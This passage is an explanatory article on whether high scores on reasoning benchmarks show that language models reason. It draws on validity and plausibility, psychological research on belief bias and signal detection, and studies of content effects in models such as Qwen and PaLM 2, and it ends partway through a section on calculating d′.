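# Do correct answers on reasoning benchmarks show that a language model reasons?

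## What a correct answer can show about reasoning

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Developers train it on very large amounts of writing. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to measure what a model can do. The score is usually the share of correct answers. Many benchmarks are designed to measure reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from given information. These range from school mathematics and logic puzzles to professional entrance exams.

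Models now score very highly on most reasoning benchmarks. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) collected results for 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used on their own models. At least one company's models had reached 80% on 27 of them. Of the other 25, 60% came out in 2025, and they expected models to reach 80% on many of those within a year or two. Deveci and Ataman also asked whether passing such a test shows reasoning or only earlier exposure to similar questions.

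Part of the rise came from a change in how models arrive at an answer. In 2022 researchers found that models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems when the prompt asked them to "think step by step", as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts. The text a model writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought, and a reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long one. The first was OpenAI's o1, from 2024. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes the usual training, in which developers first have the model imitate worked solutions written by people. They then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards outputs that earn a reward. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can supply the reward. Where that check covers only the final answer, training rewards any reasoning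 that leads to the correct answer, even if the reasoning is unsound.

High scores invite an obvious conclusion. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) concerns a model that reached 180, the maximum, on the Law School Admission Test. The median among people admitted to Harvard Law School is 174, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had scored 163. The paper describes the exam as an "exclusive measure of inferential skill" and therefore a "particularly clean benchmark" for reasoning in language models. Written out, the argument runs:

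1. The model scores highly on these items.
2. Only valid inference would produce that score on these items.
3. So the model reasons.

The conclusion follows from the two premises. The score is rarely disputed, so the experiments test premise 2. Researchers look for another way a model could get the score, then change the items so that this other way would fail. There is already reason for caution with exam-style questions. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) cites a finding by Chung and colleagues that GPT-3.5, an early model, scored higher on ReClor and LogiQA2, two benchmarks of logic questions, when the prompt told it to avoid logical reasoning.

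If premise 2 is false for some test, the score on that test is not good evidence that the model reasons, but the model may still be able to reason.

### Validity, truth and plausibility

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, whatever the argument is about. It is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. A single statement is true if things are as it describes, and plausible, or believable, if it fits what people know or usually say about the world. Validity and believability can vary independently, and the four arguments below, adapted from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, cover every combination of the two.

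| Argument | Does the conclusion follow? | Is the conclusion believable? |
|---|---|---|
| All tigers are mammals; no mammal has scales; so no tiger has scales. | Yes | Yes |
| All toasters are made of gold; anything made of gold is a time machine; so all toasters are time machines. | Yes | No |
| Every pope lives at the Vatican; John Paul II lived at the Vatican; so John Paul II was a pope. | No | Yes |
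| All basketballs are round; the Earth is round; so the Earth is a basketball. | No | No |

The toaster argument has absurd premises, but if they were true, the conclusion would have to be true. The argument about John Paul II has a true conclusion that its premises do not establish, since a gardener could live at the Vatican too. It has the same form as the basketball argument, where the fault is easier to see. The encyclopedia presents the tiger argument as sound, but one of its premises is plausible and false, because pangolins are mammals and have scales. The argument is therefore valid but not sound.

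Knowing whether an argument's premises and conclusion are true is usually not enough to determine whether the argument is valid. According to an open textbook from the CAUL OER Collective, the only exception is an argument with true premises and a false conclusion, which must be invalid.

Suppose a test presents such arguments and asks whether each conclusion follows. Someone who ignored the logic and answered "yes" to every believable conclusion would get the tigers and the basketball right, and the toasters and the pope wrong. A test item is an agreeing item if plausibility suggests the right answer, and a conflict item if it suggests the wrong one.

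### Two views of what reasoning is

How much premise 2 requires depends on what counts as reasoning, and researchers disagree about that. Some think reasoning means reliably getting the right answer across all the cases that the same rule covers, while others think it means reaching the answer by a certain kind of process.

Jiang and Zhai built a test based on the reliability view. Their problems give comparisons such as "Amy is in front of Bob" in shuffled order and ask about the two people at the ends of the line. The rule is the same for four names as for a thousand. Each problem comes in two wordings with the same answer. The second wording states some comparisons the other way round ("Bob is behind Amy"), and the model has to get both right at every size. With 1,024 names, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original wordings correctly but got both wordings right in only 56.8% of the pairs.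 A newer model, GPT-5.4, did far better when set to reason at length, scoring 99.9% and 99.4% on the two wordings, averaged over sizes up to 1,024. In a separate block with 2,048 names, it scored 94% on one wording and 65% on the other, but that block also presented the problems differently, so the number of names alone may not explain the drop. Jiang and Zhai caution that a finite set of problems can expose a failure of reliability, but success is evidence of reliability only for the sizes and wordings they tried.

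On this view, a model's inner workings are secondary. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that we want a system to apply an algorithm reliably, "regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not". Kempt and Lavie do call it reasoning, arguing that a system can learn reasoning as a behaviour by imitating and then refining what successful reasoners write, without understanding the concepts involved. They grant that the result is brittle and differs from human thought.

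The classic philosophical statement of the process view is Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). It argues that two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible conversation, yet one could be intelligent and the other not at all, because they process information differently. Block's best-known example of an unintelligent system is a machine that looks up each reply in a vast store of prepared conversations. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), which defends judging by behaviour, treats the worry that the answers "were just memorized" as the best argument on the other side. Block did not require the process to resemble the human one. He thought Martians with a quite different psychology could be fully intelligent, and he dismissed the opposing view as "crude human chauvinism".

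*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) makes the process view more exact by defining reasoning as a search through intermediate steps that adapts to the problem. The system starts from the input *x* and produces states *s*₁, *s*₂, and so on. It chooses each step based on the previous state and stops at the first state that meets a goal condition, so the number of steps is not fixed in advance. A recipe that always applies the same three operations is not reasoning under this definition, even though it has several steps, because it does not search.

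They contrast reasoning with two less demanding ways to get a correct answer. One is memorization, as when a model names the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof ("appeal to ignorance"). A person who had never met the term could not work it out. The other is learned association, which they call comprehension. Asked where Sammy might go to be where the people are, a model can choose "populated areas" because the words belong together. One of their examples of reasoning is a problem from the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Twelve letters are randomly split into six pairs, and the letters in each pair are put in alphabetical order to make a two-letter word. The solver must find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. This requires splitting the problem into cases by G's position in the word, counting the pairings in each case (1,800 and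 120), and dividing their sum by the 10,395 possible pairings.

Sorting questions in this way is less reliable than it seems, because a model can answer the same question by different methods. Nwadike and colleagues also present a LogiQA question that they say association alone could not answer. It comes from the improved version of that benchmark, on which GPT-3.5 did better when told not to reason logically. That result shows that inspecting a question cannot establish how a model will answer it, though it does not show how any model solves this one.

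A stricter version of the process view would make testing almost pointless. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, describes a language model as a mapping from each stretch of text to probabilities for the next word, and argues that its outputs reflect statistical regularities in the training data rather than logic. Højer would call what models do "inference", in the statistician's sense, rather than "reasoning". The description is accurate, but it also fits any other program that reads a limited stretch of text and produces the next word with some probability, including one that follows the rules of logic exactly, so it doesn't establish which computation a given model performs. The measurements Højer proposes, such as whether predictions stay the same when the text is replaced with a logical equivalent, are close to those of the reliability view.

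The two views differ on what counts as evidence. On the reliability view, the evidence is correct answers on fresh problems, larger problems, reworded problems and conflict items, and the chain of thought is irrelevant. On the process view, Nwadike and colleagues rank evidence by level. A score alone is Level 0 and is evidence only of task performance. Publishing the chain of thought with the score gives Level 1, which is still weak because nobody has tested the text. At Level 2, someone checks the steps and reports both the share of steps that pass and the share of solutions in which every step passes. A ten-step solution with one bad step scores 90% on the first measure and zero on the second. They would also test whether the chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the answer, by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. There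 are serious doubts about how often chains of thought would pass this test.

Jiang and Zhai's ordering problems show how the views can lead to different conclusions from the same data. The person at the front of the line appears in only one comparison, and always as the one in front. Jiang and Zhai point out that a model could find that comparison and answer correctly without connecting any others. If it did this every time, it would meet the reliability condition for these questions without having linked a chain of comparisons. But reliability does rule out some processes. A thousand names can be arranged in more than 10^2,500 orders, so no machine could store an answer for each, and Block's memorizer is not a plausible explanation of success at that size.

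A wrong answer also does not necessarily show that a model cannot reason. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws on the distinction in cognitive science between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on a particular occasion. A child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because the question is confusingly worded. Prompt format or a limit on output length can similarly cause a model to fail.

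### Other routes to a correct answer

A rival explanation is any route to a correct answer other than the inference that the item's designer had in mind. Five matter most.

Chance is the simplest. On items with two options, blind guessing is right half the time.

Plausibility is a more serious alternative explanation for correct answers from language models than from most machines, because language models learn from what people write, and people mostly write believable things. A model that accepts the argument about tigers may only be matching its training text, but that can't explain why a model accepts the argument about toasters, which conflicts with that text.

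Cues in the answer format can also produce correct answers. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models, most with openly available weights, on 14,320 short yes-or-no questions. A typical question states that someone will probably be at a party and asks whether it is true that the person might be there. Other versions ask whether it is false, which reverses the right answer. Most of the models favoured "yes" or "no" regardless of the logic. Average accuracy can hide this bias, because a model that always answers "yes" scores 80% if "yes" is right on 80% of the items. Hasan and colleagues therefore report a "competence floor", which is a model's accuracy on the items where "yes" is right or on those where "no" is right, whichever is lower. A model that always answers "yes" has a floor of zero. Only 9 of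 the 29 models had a floor above chance.

Recall can also explain a correct answer whenever the question, or one very like it, was in the training text. Nwadike and colleagues point out that recall need not be word for word. A model that has seen three problems of some kind may have to work out the fourth, while a model that has seen ten thousand can treat the next as a familiar pattern. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of a graduate economics exam, tried to distinguish recalling a pattern from constructing an answer. Adding a red herring that left the problem and its solution unchanged cut accuracy by about twelve percentage points. The drop shows that some of the original score depended on the wording, but it is weaker evidence of recall, since a red herring can also mislead someone who is working the problem out.

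The remaining alternative to reasoning is a shortcut, a procedure that gets the answer while skipping the step under test. For example, a model might look up the one comparison that mentions the person at the front of the line. Unlike recall, a shortcut can work on problems that no one has ever seen.

Researchers distinguish valid inference from a rival explanation by using a control, which is a changed version of the test on which the two explanations predict different scores. The further apart the predicted scores are, the better the control can distinguish the explanations.

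### How much one correct answer counts

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. If the ratio is 1, the observation does not help to choose between them. If the ratio is 19, the observation multiplies the odds in favour of the first explanation by 19.

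Suppose two test-takers answer a test with two options per item. The reasoner works out what follows and is right 95% of the time on every kind of item. The plausibility-follower ignores the logic and picks the believable option 95% of the time. On an agreeing item, the believable option is correct, so the two are equally likely to answer correctly (0.95 / 0.95 = 1). On a conflict item, the believable option is wrong, so the follower is right only 5% of the time and the reasoner is 19 times as likely to answer correctly (0.95 / 0.05 = 19).

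If someone starts out thinking the two explanations are equally likely, one correct answer on a conflict item moves the odds to 19 to 1 in favour of reasoning, while a thousand correct answers on agreeing items leave them at 1 to 1. An error on a conflict item favours the follower by 19 to 1, and errors on agreeing items also leave the odds unchanged.

Most tests contain an undisclosed mix of the two kinds of item. If 90% of the items are agreeing, the follower's expected score is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, or 86%, even though it ignores the logic.

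A natural response is to correct for guessing, which examiners have done since multiple-choice tests came into wide use. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, gives the standard formula, *R* − *W*/(*C* − 1), where *R* is the number of right answers, *W* the number of wrong ones and *C* the number of options. A candidate with 25 right and 12 wrong on a five-option test gets 25 − 12/4 = 22. When the candidate answers every item, dividing by the number of items turns this into

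(*p* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*),

where *p* is the share of right answers and *k* the number of options. Random guessing then scores 0 and perfection scores 1. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* announced the same rescaling for a public ranking of language models in 2024, so that a raw 50 on a two-option benchmark became 0.

For the plausibility-follower the formula gives (0.86 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.72.

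| Test-taker | Agreeing items | Conflict items | Score, 90% agreeing | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoner | 95% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Plausibility-follower | 95% | 5% | 86% | 72% |
| Random guesser | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The correction reduces the guesser's score to zero and leaves the plausibility-follower with 72%. It assumes that a candidate either knows the answer or guesses blindly among all the options, an assumption that Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called "usually totally implausible". Frary shows that a candidate who knows none of the answers to fifteen four-option items, but can rule out one wrong option on each, will on average keep 1⅔ points after the correction. The plausibility-follower is an extreme case of this, with a systematic preference that happens to match the answer key. Frary also notes that when nobody leaves an item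 blank, the correction only stretches and shifts the raw scores. The ranking of candidates therefore stays the same.

Making half of the items conflict items lowers the follower's raw score to 50% and its corrected score to zero, which the formula alone cannot do. Reporting the conflict items separately also works, since the follower gets 5% of them right.

Unlike these test-takers, a real model may reason on some items and follow plausibility on others, and its errors on similar items tend to be correlated, so multiplying ratios item by item overstates the evidence. The comparison also covers only two explanations, reasoning and following plausibility, and any other explanation needs its own control. For example, a model that has memorized the answer key also gets conflict items right, so a correct answer on one has a ratio of about 1 when reasoning is compared with memorization.

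### Whether the route matters

In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and AI systems have since produced other new theorems with proofs that a computer has checked. The systems could not have recalled these proofs, because the proofs did not yet exist. A correct proof is a valid argument whatever produced it, so language models can produce valid arguments. A high score on a particular exam may not show the same ability, because a model might get the answers in ways that could not prove a new theorem, such as recall.

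Some researchers doubt that how a model reaches its answer deserves so much attention. Sébastien Bubeck, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that the aim is to build models that solve important problems and speed up research, and that it is "more productive to talk about what they can do" than about why they can do it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, partly agreed. She pointed to AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which scientists use even though nobody fully understands the statistical associations it relies on. But Mitchell also wanted "the right answer for the right reason", so that people can trust the models in fields where nobody can check the result.

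Their disagreement depends on whether that check is available. If a proof checker or a laboratory test verifies each answer, a user doesn't need to know how the model reached it. Without such a check, as with much legal or medical advice, the user relies on the test score to predict how the model will do on new cases. That prediction is only as good as the assumption about how the model reaches its answers. The model that scored 86% by choosing believable answers would be right 5% of the time in cases where the believable answer is wrong.

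## How people judge arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions

Psychologists tested people on conflict items decades before anyone tested language models on them. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) popularized the design that most later studies use. Its items are syllogisms, arguments in which two premises and a conclusion relate three categories. They cover the same four combinations of validity and believability as the arguments about tigers, toasters, popes and basketballs, so researchers can measure the effect of logic separately from the effect of belief.

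The table shows one set of arguments, slightly reworded, with the share of people who accepted each kind as valid.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | No cigarettes are cheap; some addictive things are cheap; so some addictive things are not cigarettes. **92%** | No addictive things are cheap; some cigarettes are cheap; so some cigarettes are not addictive. **46%** |
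| Invalid | No addictive things are cheap; some cigarettes are cheap; so some addictive things are not cigarettes. **92%** | No cigarettes are cheap; some addictive things are cheap; so some cigarettes are not addictive. **8%** |

In the valid argument with the believable conclusion, the cheap addictive things cannot be cigarettes, so the conclusion follows. The invalid argument below it has the same conclusion, but its premises allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette.

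Twenty-four undergraduates each judged four arguments, one of each kind and each on a different topic. The premises appeared in a short passage written like a news article. The instructions told participants to treat everything in the passage as true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. Other psychologists had argued that people reason logically but misread "all A are B" as "all B are A". Evans and colleagues chose premises that mean the same in either direction, such as "no A are B" and "no B are A", so that this kind of misreading could not cause errors.

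### Three effects and how psychologists read them

Researchers usually summarize the four rates with three differences. The logic effect is the average acceptance rate for valid arguments minus the average for invalid ones:

(0.92 + 0.46)/2 − (0.92 + 0.08)/2 = 0.19.

The belief effect is the same comparison between believable and unbelievable conclusions:

(0.92 + 0.92)/2 − (0.46 + 0.08)/2 = 0.65.

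The interaction compares how far people separated valid from invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable and when it was not:

(0.92 − 0.92) − (0.46 − 0.08) = −0.38.

Psychologists took the logic effect as evidence that people can reason deductively, if imperfectly. They called people's tendency to accept believable conclusions belief bias. Researchers who study language models usually use the term content effect for a change in accuracy on a logical task that depends on how believable its subject matter is. In this experiment, people were right on 92% of the agreeing items and 27% of the conflict items.

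The interaction attracted the most attention because it seemed to show that people reason better when they do not believe the conclusion. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers came to treat the interaction as a basic fact that any theory of belief bias had to explain.

Evans and colleagues considered three explanations. People might accept a believable conclusion without checking it and examine the argument only when they disagree. They might misunderstand what "necessarily follows" means, since the invalid conclusions were compatible with the premises. Or the materials might have been uneven, since a separate group had rated the believable conclusions very believable but the unbelievable ones only mildly unbelievable.

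In two further experiments, some or all of the participants thought aloud. About a quarter of the time, they mentioned a premise before the conclusion, which Evans and colleagues took as a sign that they were reasoning from the premises. In these cases they still accepted 54% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 73% when they mentioned only the conclusion. Reasoning from the premises therefore seems to reduce belief bias without removing it. The recordings also provided evidence against the idea that people skip checking an argument when they agree with its conclusion. People went on to consider the premises only slightly more often when the conclusion was unbelievable, and the difference was too small to produce the interaction.

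### Separating discrimination from the threshold

Reading the interaction as a difference in reasoning ability requires assuming a straight-line relation between ability and acceptance rates. Under that assumption, if people became readier to answer "valid" but reasoned no better or worse, their acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments would rise by the same number of percentage points. That cannot always happen, because a rate already at 92% can rise by only eight points.

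Signal detection theory avoids this assumption. In this theory, a person answers "valid" whenever an argument's apparent strength is above a threshold. Valid arguments tend to seem stronger than invalid ones, but the two ranges overlap. Accepting a valid argument is a hit, and accepting an invalid one is a false alarm.

In the simplest version, the strengths of valid and invalid arguments form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is the judge's discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"):

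d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the judge cannot tell valid from invalid arguments at all.

A judge with a d′ of 1 and a threshold midway between the two centres accepts 69% of valid arguments and 31% of invalid ones, a gap of 38 points. If the judge lowers the threshold by one standard deviation, the rates become 93% and 69%, and the gap shrinks to 24 points. Subtracting percentages would give an interaction of −0.14, although the judge's ability to tell the arguments apart has not changed.

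Researchers can test which account fits by plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at several thresholds, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC). If the straight-line assumption holds, moving the threshold moves the point along a straight line. If strengths follow bell curves, the point moves along an arc. Two conditions that differ only in threshold lie on the same arc, while better discrimination produces a higher arc. Researchers get several thresholds from the same people by asking them how confident they are in each answer. Counting only the "very sure it is valid" answers gives a strict threshold, and including less confident answers gives a more lenient one.

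Evans and colleagues did not collect such ratings, but their published rates are enough to calculate d′. In their first experiment, d′ is z(0.92) − z(0.92) = 0 for believable conclusions and z(0.46) − z(0.08) = 1.3 for unbelievable ones.

| 1983 experiment | People | Believable: valid / invalid accepted | Unbelievable: valid / invalid accepted | Interaction | d′, believable | d′, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
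| 1 | 24 | 92% / 92% | 46% / 8% | −0.38 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 64 | 86% / 66% | 62% / 13% | −0.29 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 32 | 91% / 67% | 53% / 6% | −0.23 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

A shifted threshold does not fully explain these results, since d′ is higher for unbelievable conclusions in all three experiments. But the d′ of 0 for believable conclusions in the first experiment depends on the answers of only two students. If the students had discriminated as well with believable conclusions as with unbelievable ones, while still accepting 92% of the invalid arguments, they would have accepted 99.7% of the valid ones, which means all 24 students instead of 22. The later experiments are better evidence of a difference because they collected more judgements and had fewer rates near the limit.

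### The dispute over whether belief affects discrimination

In 2010 Dube, Rotello and Heit challenged the standard reading. They collected confidence ratings and found that the receiver operating characteristics (ROCs) were curved, and that arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions fell on the same curve. They concluded that a believable conclusion makes people more willing to call an argument valid but doesn't change how well they distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones. This contradicted nearly every existing theory.

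*The Neural Correlates of Belief Bias* (Rotello and Heit, 2014) gives the rates from two of these experiments. In one, people accepted 86% of valid and 61% of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable, and 68% of valid and 32% of invalid arguments when it was unbelievable. The gap between valid and invalid arguments was therefore 11 percentage points smaller for believable conclusions (an interaction of −0.11), but the values of d′ were close, at 0.80 for believable conclusions and 0.94 for unbelievable ones.

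The other experiment used abstract arguments, whose conclusions were neither believable nor unbelievable. Half were valid, but the researchers told one group that 85% were valid and another group that 15% were. The first group accepted 79% of valid and 67% of invalid arguments, and the second accepted 55% and 31%. Treating the first group's arguments as the "believable" ones gives an interaction of −0.12, so changing people's expectations was enough to produce the pattern. This change may have affected more than their thresholds, however, because d′ also differed between the groups (0.37 and 0.62).

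Klauer and Kellen objected in 2011 that a model in which a person either detects whether an argument is valid or guesses can also produce curved ROCs. Their version of this model fitted the data better and implied that belief affects how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones, as well as how readily they say "valid". Dube, Rotello and Heit replied that it fitted better only because it was more flexible. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* (Trippas, Handley and Verde, 2014) summarizes the exchange.

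Another problem with the 2010 analysis was that it pooled answers from different people. Trippas and colleagues illustrate this with two people who both have a d′ of 1. The cautious one accepts 31% of valid and 7% of invalid arguments, and the lenient one accepts 84% and 50%. Averaging their rates gives a d′ of only 0.76. If people's thresholds vary more for believable conclusions than for unbelievable ones, pooling can create a false difference in discrimination or hide a real one.

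Their meta-analysis avoided this by modelling differences between people, argument forms and studies. It covered 22 studies with confidence ratings and 993 participants. Discriminability, on a scale close to d′, was 0.62 for believable conclusions (95% interval 0.46–0.78) and 0.67 for unbelievable ones (0.52–0.83). A Bayes factor of 7.34 gave substantial but not overwhelming support for practically no difference between the two. Almost all the studies drew on the same 16 argument forms, so the result may not extend to every kind of syllogism.

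Averaging also hides differences between people. In one of the studies, 182 participants had taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three short problems with tempting wrong answers. The 111 people who solved at least one had a d′ of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones. The 71 who solved none had 0.49 and 0.55. Stronger reasoners therefore discriminated better when they disbelieved the conclusion, as the older theories predicted, while weaker reasoners showed little difference.

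Another way to control for the threshold is to show people two arguments at once and ask which is valid, so that a general readiness to say "valid" cannot help. Trippas, Verde and Handley (2014), in *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, initially found no belief bias with this method, but people judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately when they could view only one set of premises at a time. Whether belief affects how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones seems to depend on both the person and how they do the task.

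### What a shifted threshold means

Even when believability doesn't affect how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones, it is uncertain why they accept believable arguments more often. They might set a lower threshold for accepting a believable argument, or believable arguments might seem stronger to them whether or not they are valid. Singmann and Kellen (2014), in *Concerns with the SDT approach to causal conditional reasoning*, point out that both explanations can produce exactly the same hits and false alarms. They find a changing threshold less plausible, because other research suggests that people rarely change their threshold from one item to the next.

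In *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017) tried to determine whether believable arguments seem stronger or people set a lower threshold for accepting them. They gave one group only believable conclusions and another only unbelievable ones. They reasoned that if believable arguments merely seemed stronger, each group would set its threshold to suit its own arguments, and the groups would accept similar shares. Instead, the believable group accepted 82% of valid and 58% of invalid arguments, while the unbelievable group accepted 75% and 34%. In the fitted model, the groups differed in threshold but not in discriminability.

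Stephens and colleagues concluded that people require more evidence before accepting an unbelievable conclusion. Their inference depends on the two groups having set their thresholds independently. But both groups began with the same four abstract practice problems and could have carried over a common standard from them.

### Consequences for testing any reasoner

Many studies report a content effect as the gap in accuracy between agreeing and conflict items. Rotello and Heit show why this gap is a poor measure of reasoning. Write *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate, with *B* for believable and *U* for unbelievable conclusions. If all four kinds of argument are equally common, then

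accuracy on agreeing items = ½(*H*<sub>B</sub> + 1 − *F*<sub>U</sub>),

accuracy on conflict items = ½(*H*<sub>U</sub> + 1 − *F*<sub>B</sub>),

and the difference between them is

½(*H*<sub>B</sub> + *F*<sub>B</sub>) − ½(*H*<sub>U</sub> + *F*<sub>U</sub>).

The gap is the overall rate of answering "valid" to arguments with believable conclusions minus the rate for arguments with unbelievable ones. It measures how much more readily someone accepts believable conclusions, so a good judge of validity and a poor one can have the same gap.

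A judge can score far below chance on conflict items and still discriminate well between valid and invalid arguments. Suppose a judge has a d′ of 2 but is very lenient towards believable conclusions and very strict towards unbelievable ones. This judge might accept 99.9% of valid and 84% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 16% of valid and 0.1% of invalid arguments with unbelievable ones. It would then score 16% on conflict items, while the plausibility-follower from the earlier comparison would score 5%. Both seem to be following belief on these items, but the follower has a d′ of 0 for each kind of conclusion.

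A study has to report all four acceptance rates to distinguish the two. It also needs many items, because the informative rates are so close to 0% and 100%.

A content effect alone cannot prove that a person or a language model does not reason. The 1983 students scored below chance on conflict items, yet when the conclusion was unbelievable, they accepted valid arguments almost six times as often as invalid ones. A shifted threshold still causes errors, however, and the imagined judge would accept 84% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

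## Language models given the same kind of arguments

Language models also judge arguments more accurately when valid arguments have believable conclusions and invalid ones have unbelievable conclusions. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, found this in models from 2022 and 2023, including Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The classic test items appear in articles and course materials, so a model might have seen them with their answers. To address this, they wrote new items with the same logical structures. They also wrote versions with nonsense words, such as "kleegs are smaller than feps", on which a test-taker who relied on plausibility could only guess.

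The easiest of the three tasks was to complete a comparison such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…". The options were that seas are bigger than puddles, which is true but contradicts the premise, and that seas are smaller, which is false but follows from it. People and models both did well, and believability had no significant effect on their accuracy.

The second task used syllogisms. People and all the models were more accurate on agreeing items than on conflict items. The models differed more on the nonsense versions, where the PaLM 2 models could still tell valid from invalid arguments fairly well, but GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla, an older Google model, tended to answer "valid" regardless of the logic.

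The third was the Wason selection task, a puzzle from the 1960s. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. People must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The correct choice is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 3 could. Most people choose D and 3. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21.

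In Lampinen and colleagues' version, people and models both had to choose exactly two cards, so a random choice was right one time in six. The human participants did little better than chance. The larger models generally did better than the people, and they too did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. A content effect can therefore occur in a system that outperforms people on the same task.

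The study had 985 human participants, and the syllogisms that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models. Lampinen and colleagues suggested two possible reasons. Models may copy errors people make in writing, or they may learn to favour believable statements because most of the text they have to predict is believable. The experiments could not distinguish between these explanations.

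### A formula for the content effect

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, ran a more systematic test with 1,280 syllogisms. The two premises of a syllogism can combine in 64 ways, and 27 of these allow a valid conclusion if every category has at least one member. Bertolazzi and colleagues filled in each combination with ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. They did this once with a true conclusion and once with a false one. Two of the valid arguments have the same form:

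- All labradors are canines; all labradors are dogs; so some dogs are canines.
- All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats.

They tested ten open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model answered either with a single word or after writing a chain of thought. The table gives the accuracy of two of these models on the test set, which was 30% of the arguments.

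| | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, one word | 100% | 60.9% | 67.5% | 98.0% | 0.348 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | 98.7% | 93.1% | 86.6% | 100% | 0.096 |
| Qwen3-14B, one word | 97.3% | 60.9% | 90.8% | 97.1% | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-14B, chain of thought | 95.3% | 92.5% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 0.014 |

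To calculate the content effect, write *A* for accuracy, with V for valid and N for invalid arguments, and P for plausible and I for implausible conclusions. Then

content effect = ½[(*A*<sub>VP</sub> − *A*<sub>VI</sub>) + (*A*<sub>NI</sub> − *A*<sub>NP</sub>)].

For Qwen2.5-32B answering in one word, this is

½[(1.000 − 0.609) + (0.980 − 0.675)] = 0.348.

A model that accepted every plausible conclusion and rejected every implausible one would score 1, and a model whose accuracy did not depend on plausibility would score 0. (The last row of the table works out at 0.018 rather than the printed 0.014, which makes no practical difference.)

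The result is accuracy on agreeing items minus accuracy on conflict items. As with people, it measures how readily a model accepts plausible conclusions rather than how well it judges validity.

The content effects of the ten models ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 without a chain of thought and from −0.006 to 0.147 with one. With a chain of thought, every model was right at least 89% of the time. The effect shrank in every model except Qwen3-32B, where it was already small and stayed at 0.06.

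Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) found in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a chain of thought helped less. They multiplied each model's accuracy by one minus its gap between agreeing and conflict items, so that a biased model scored lower. With a chain of thought, the average score for six models rose from 58 to 72 out of 100.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tested three of the six models, and their figures can be converted to the same scale. The two studies nearly agree on Qwen2.5-7B, which rose from 51 to 82 in one and from 44 to about 76 in the other. For the other two models, Maraia and colleagues found smaller improvements. Qwen3-14B rose from 72 to 83 in their study and from 68 to about 96 in Bertolazzi and colleagues' study, while Gemma 3 12B rose from 79 to 87 and from 76 to 94, respectively. One possible reason is that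 Maraia and colleagues limited the chain of thought to 512 tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word), which may have cut off some answers, especially those of Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model.

### Whether the threshold or the discrimination changes

Bertolazzi and colleagues did not calculate d′, which measures how well a judge tells valid from invalid arguments, but their accuracies are enough to calculate it, again assuming bell curves of equal width. Qwen3-14B is convenient for this because none of its one-word rates is exactly 0% or 100%, where d′ has no finite value.

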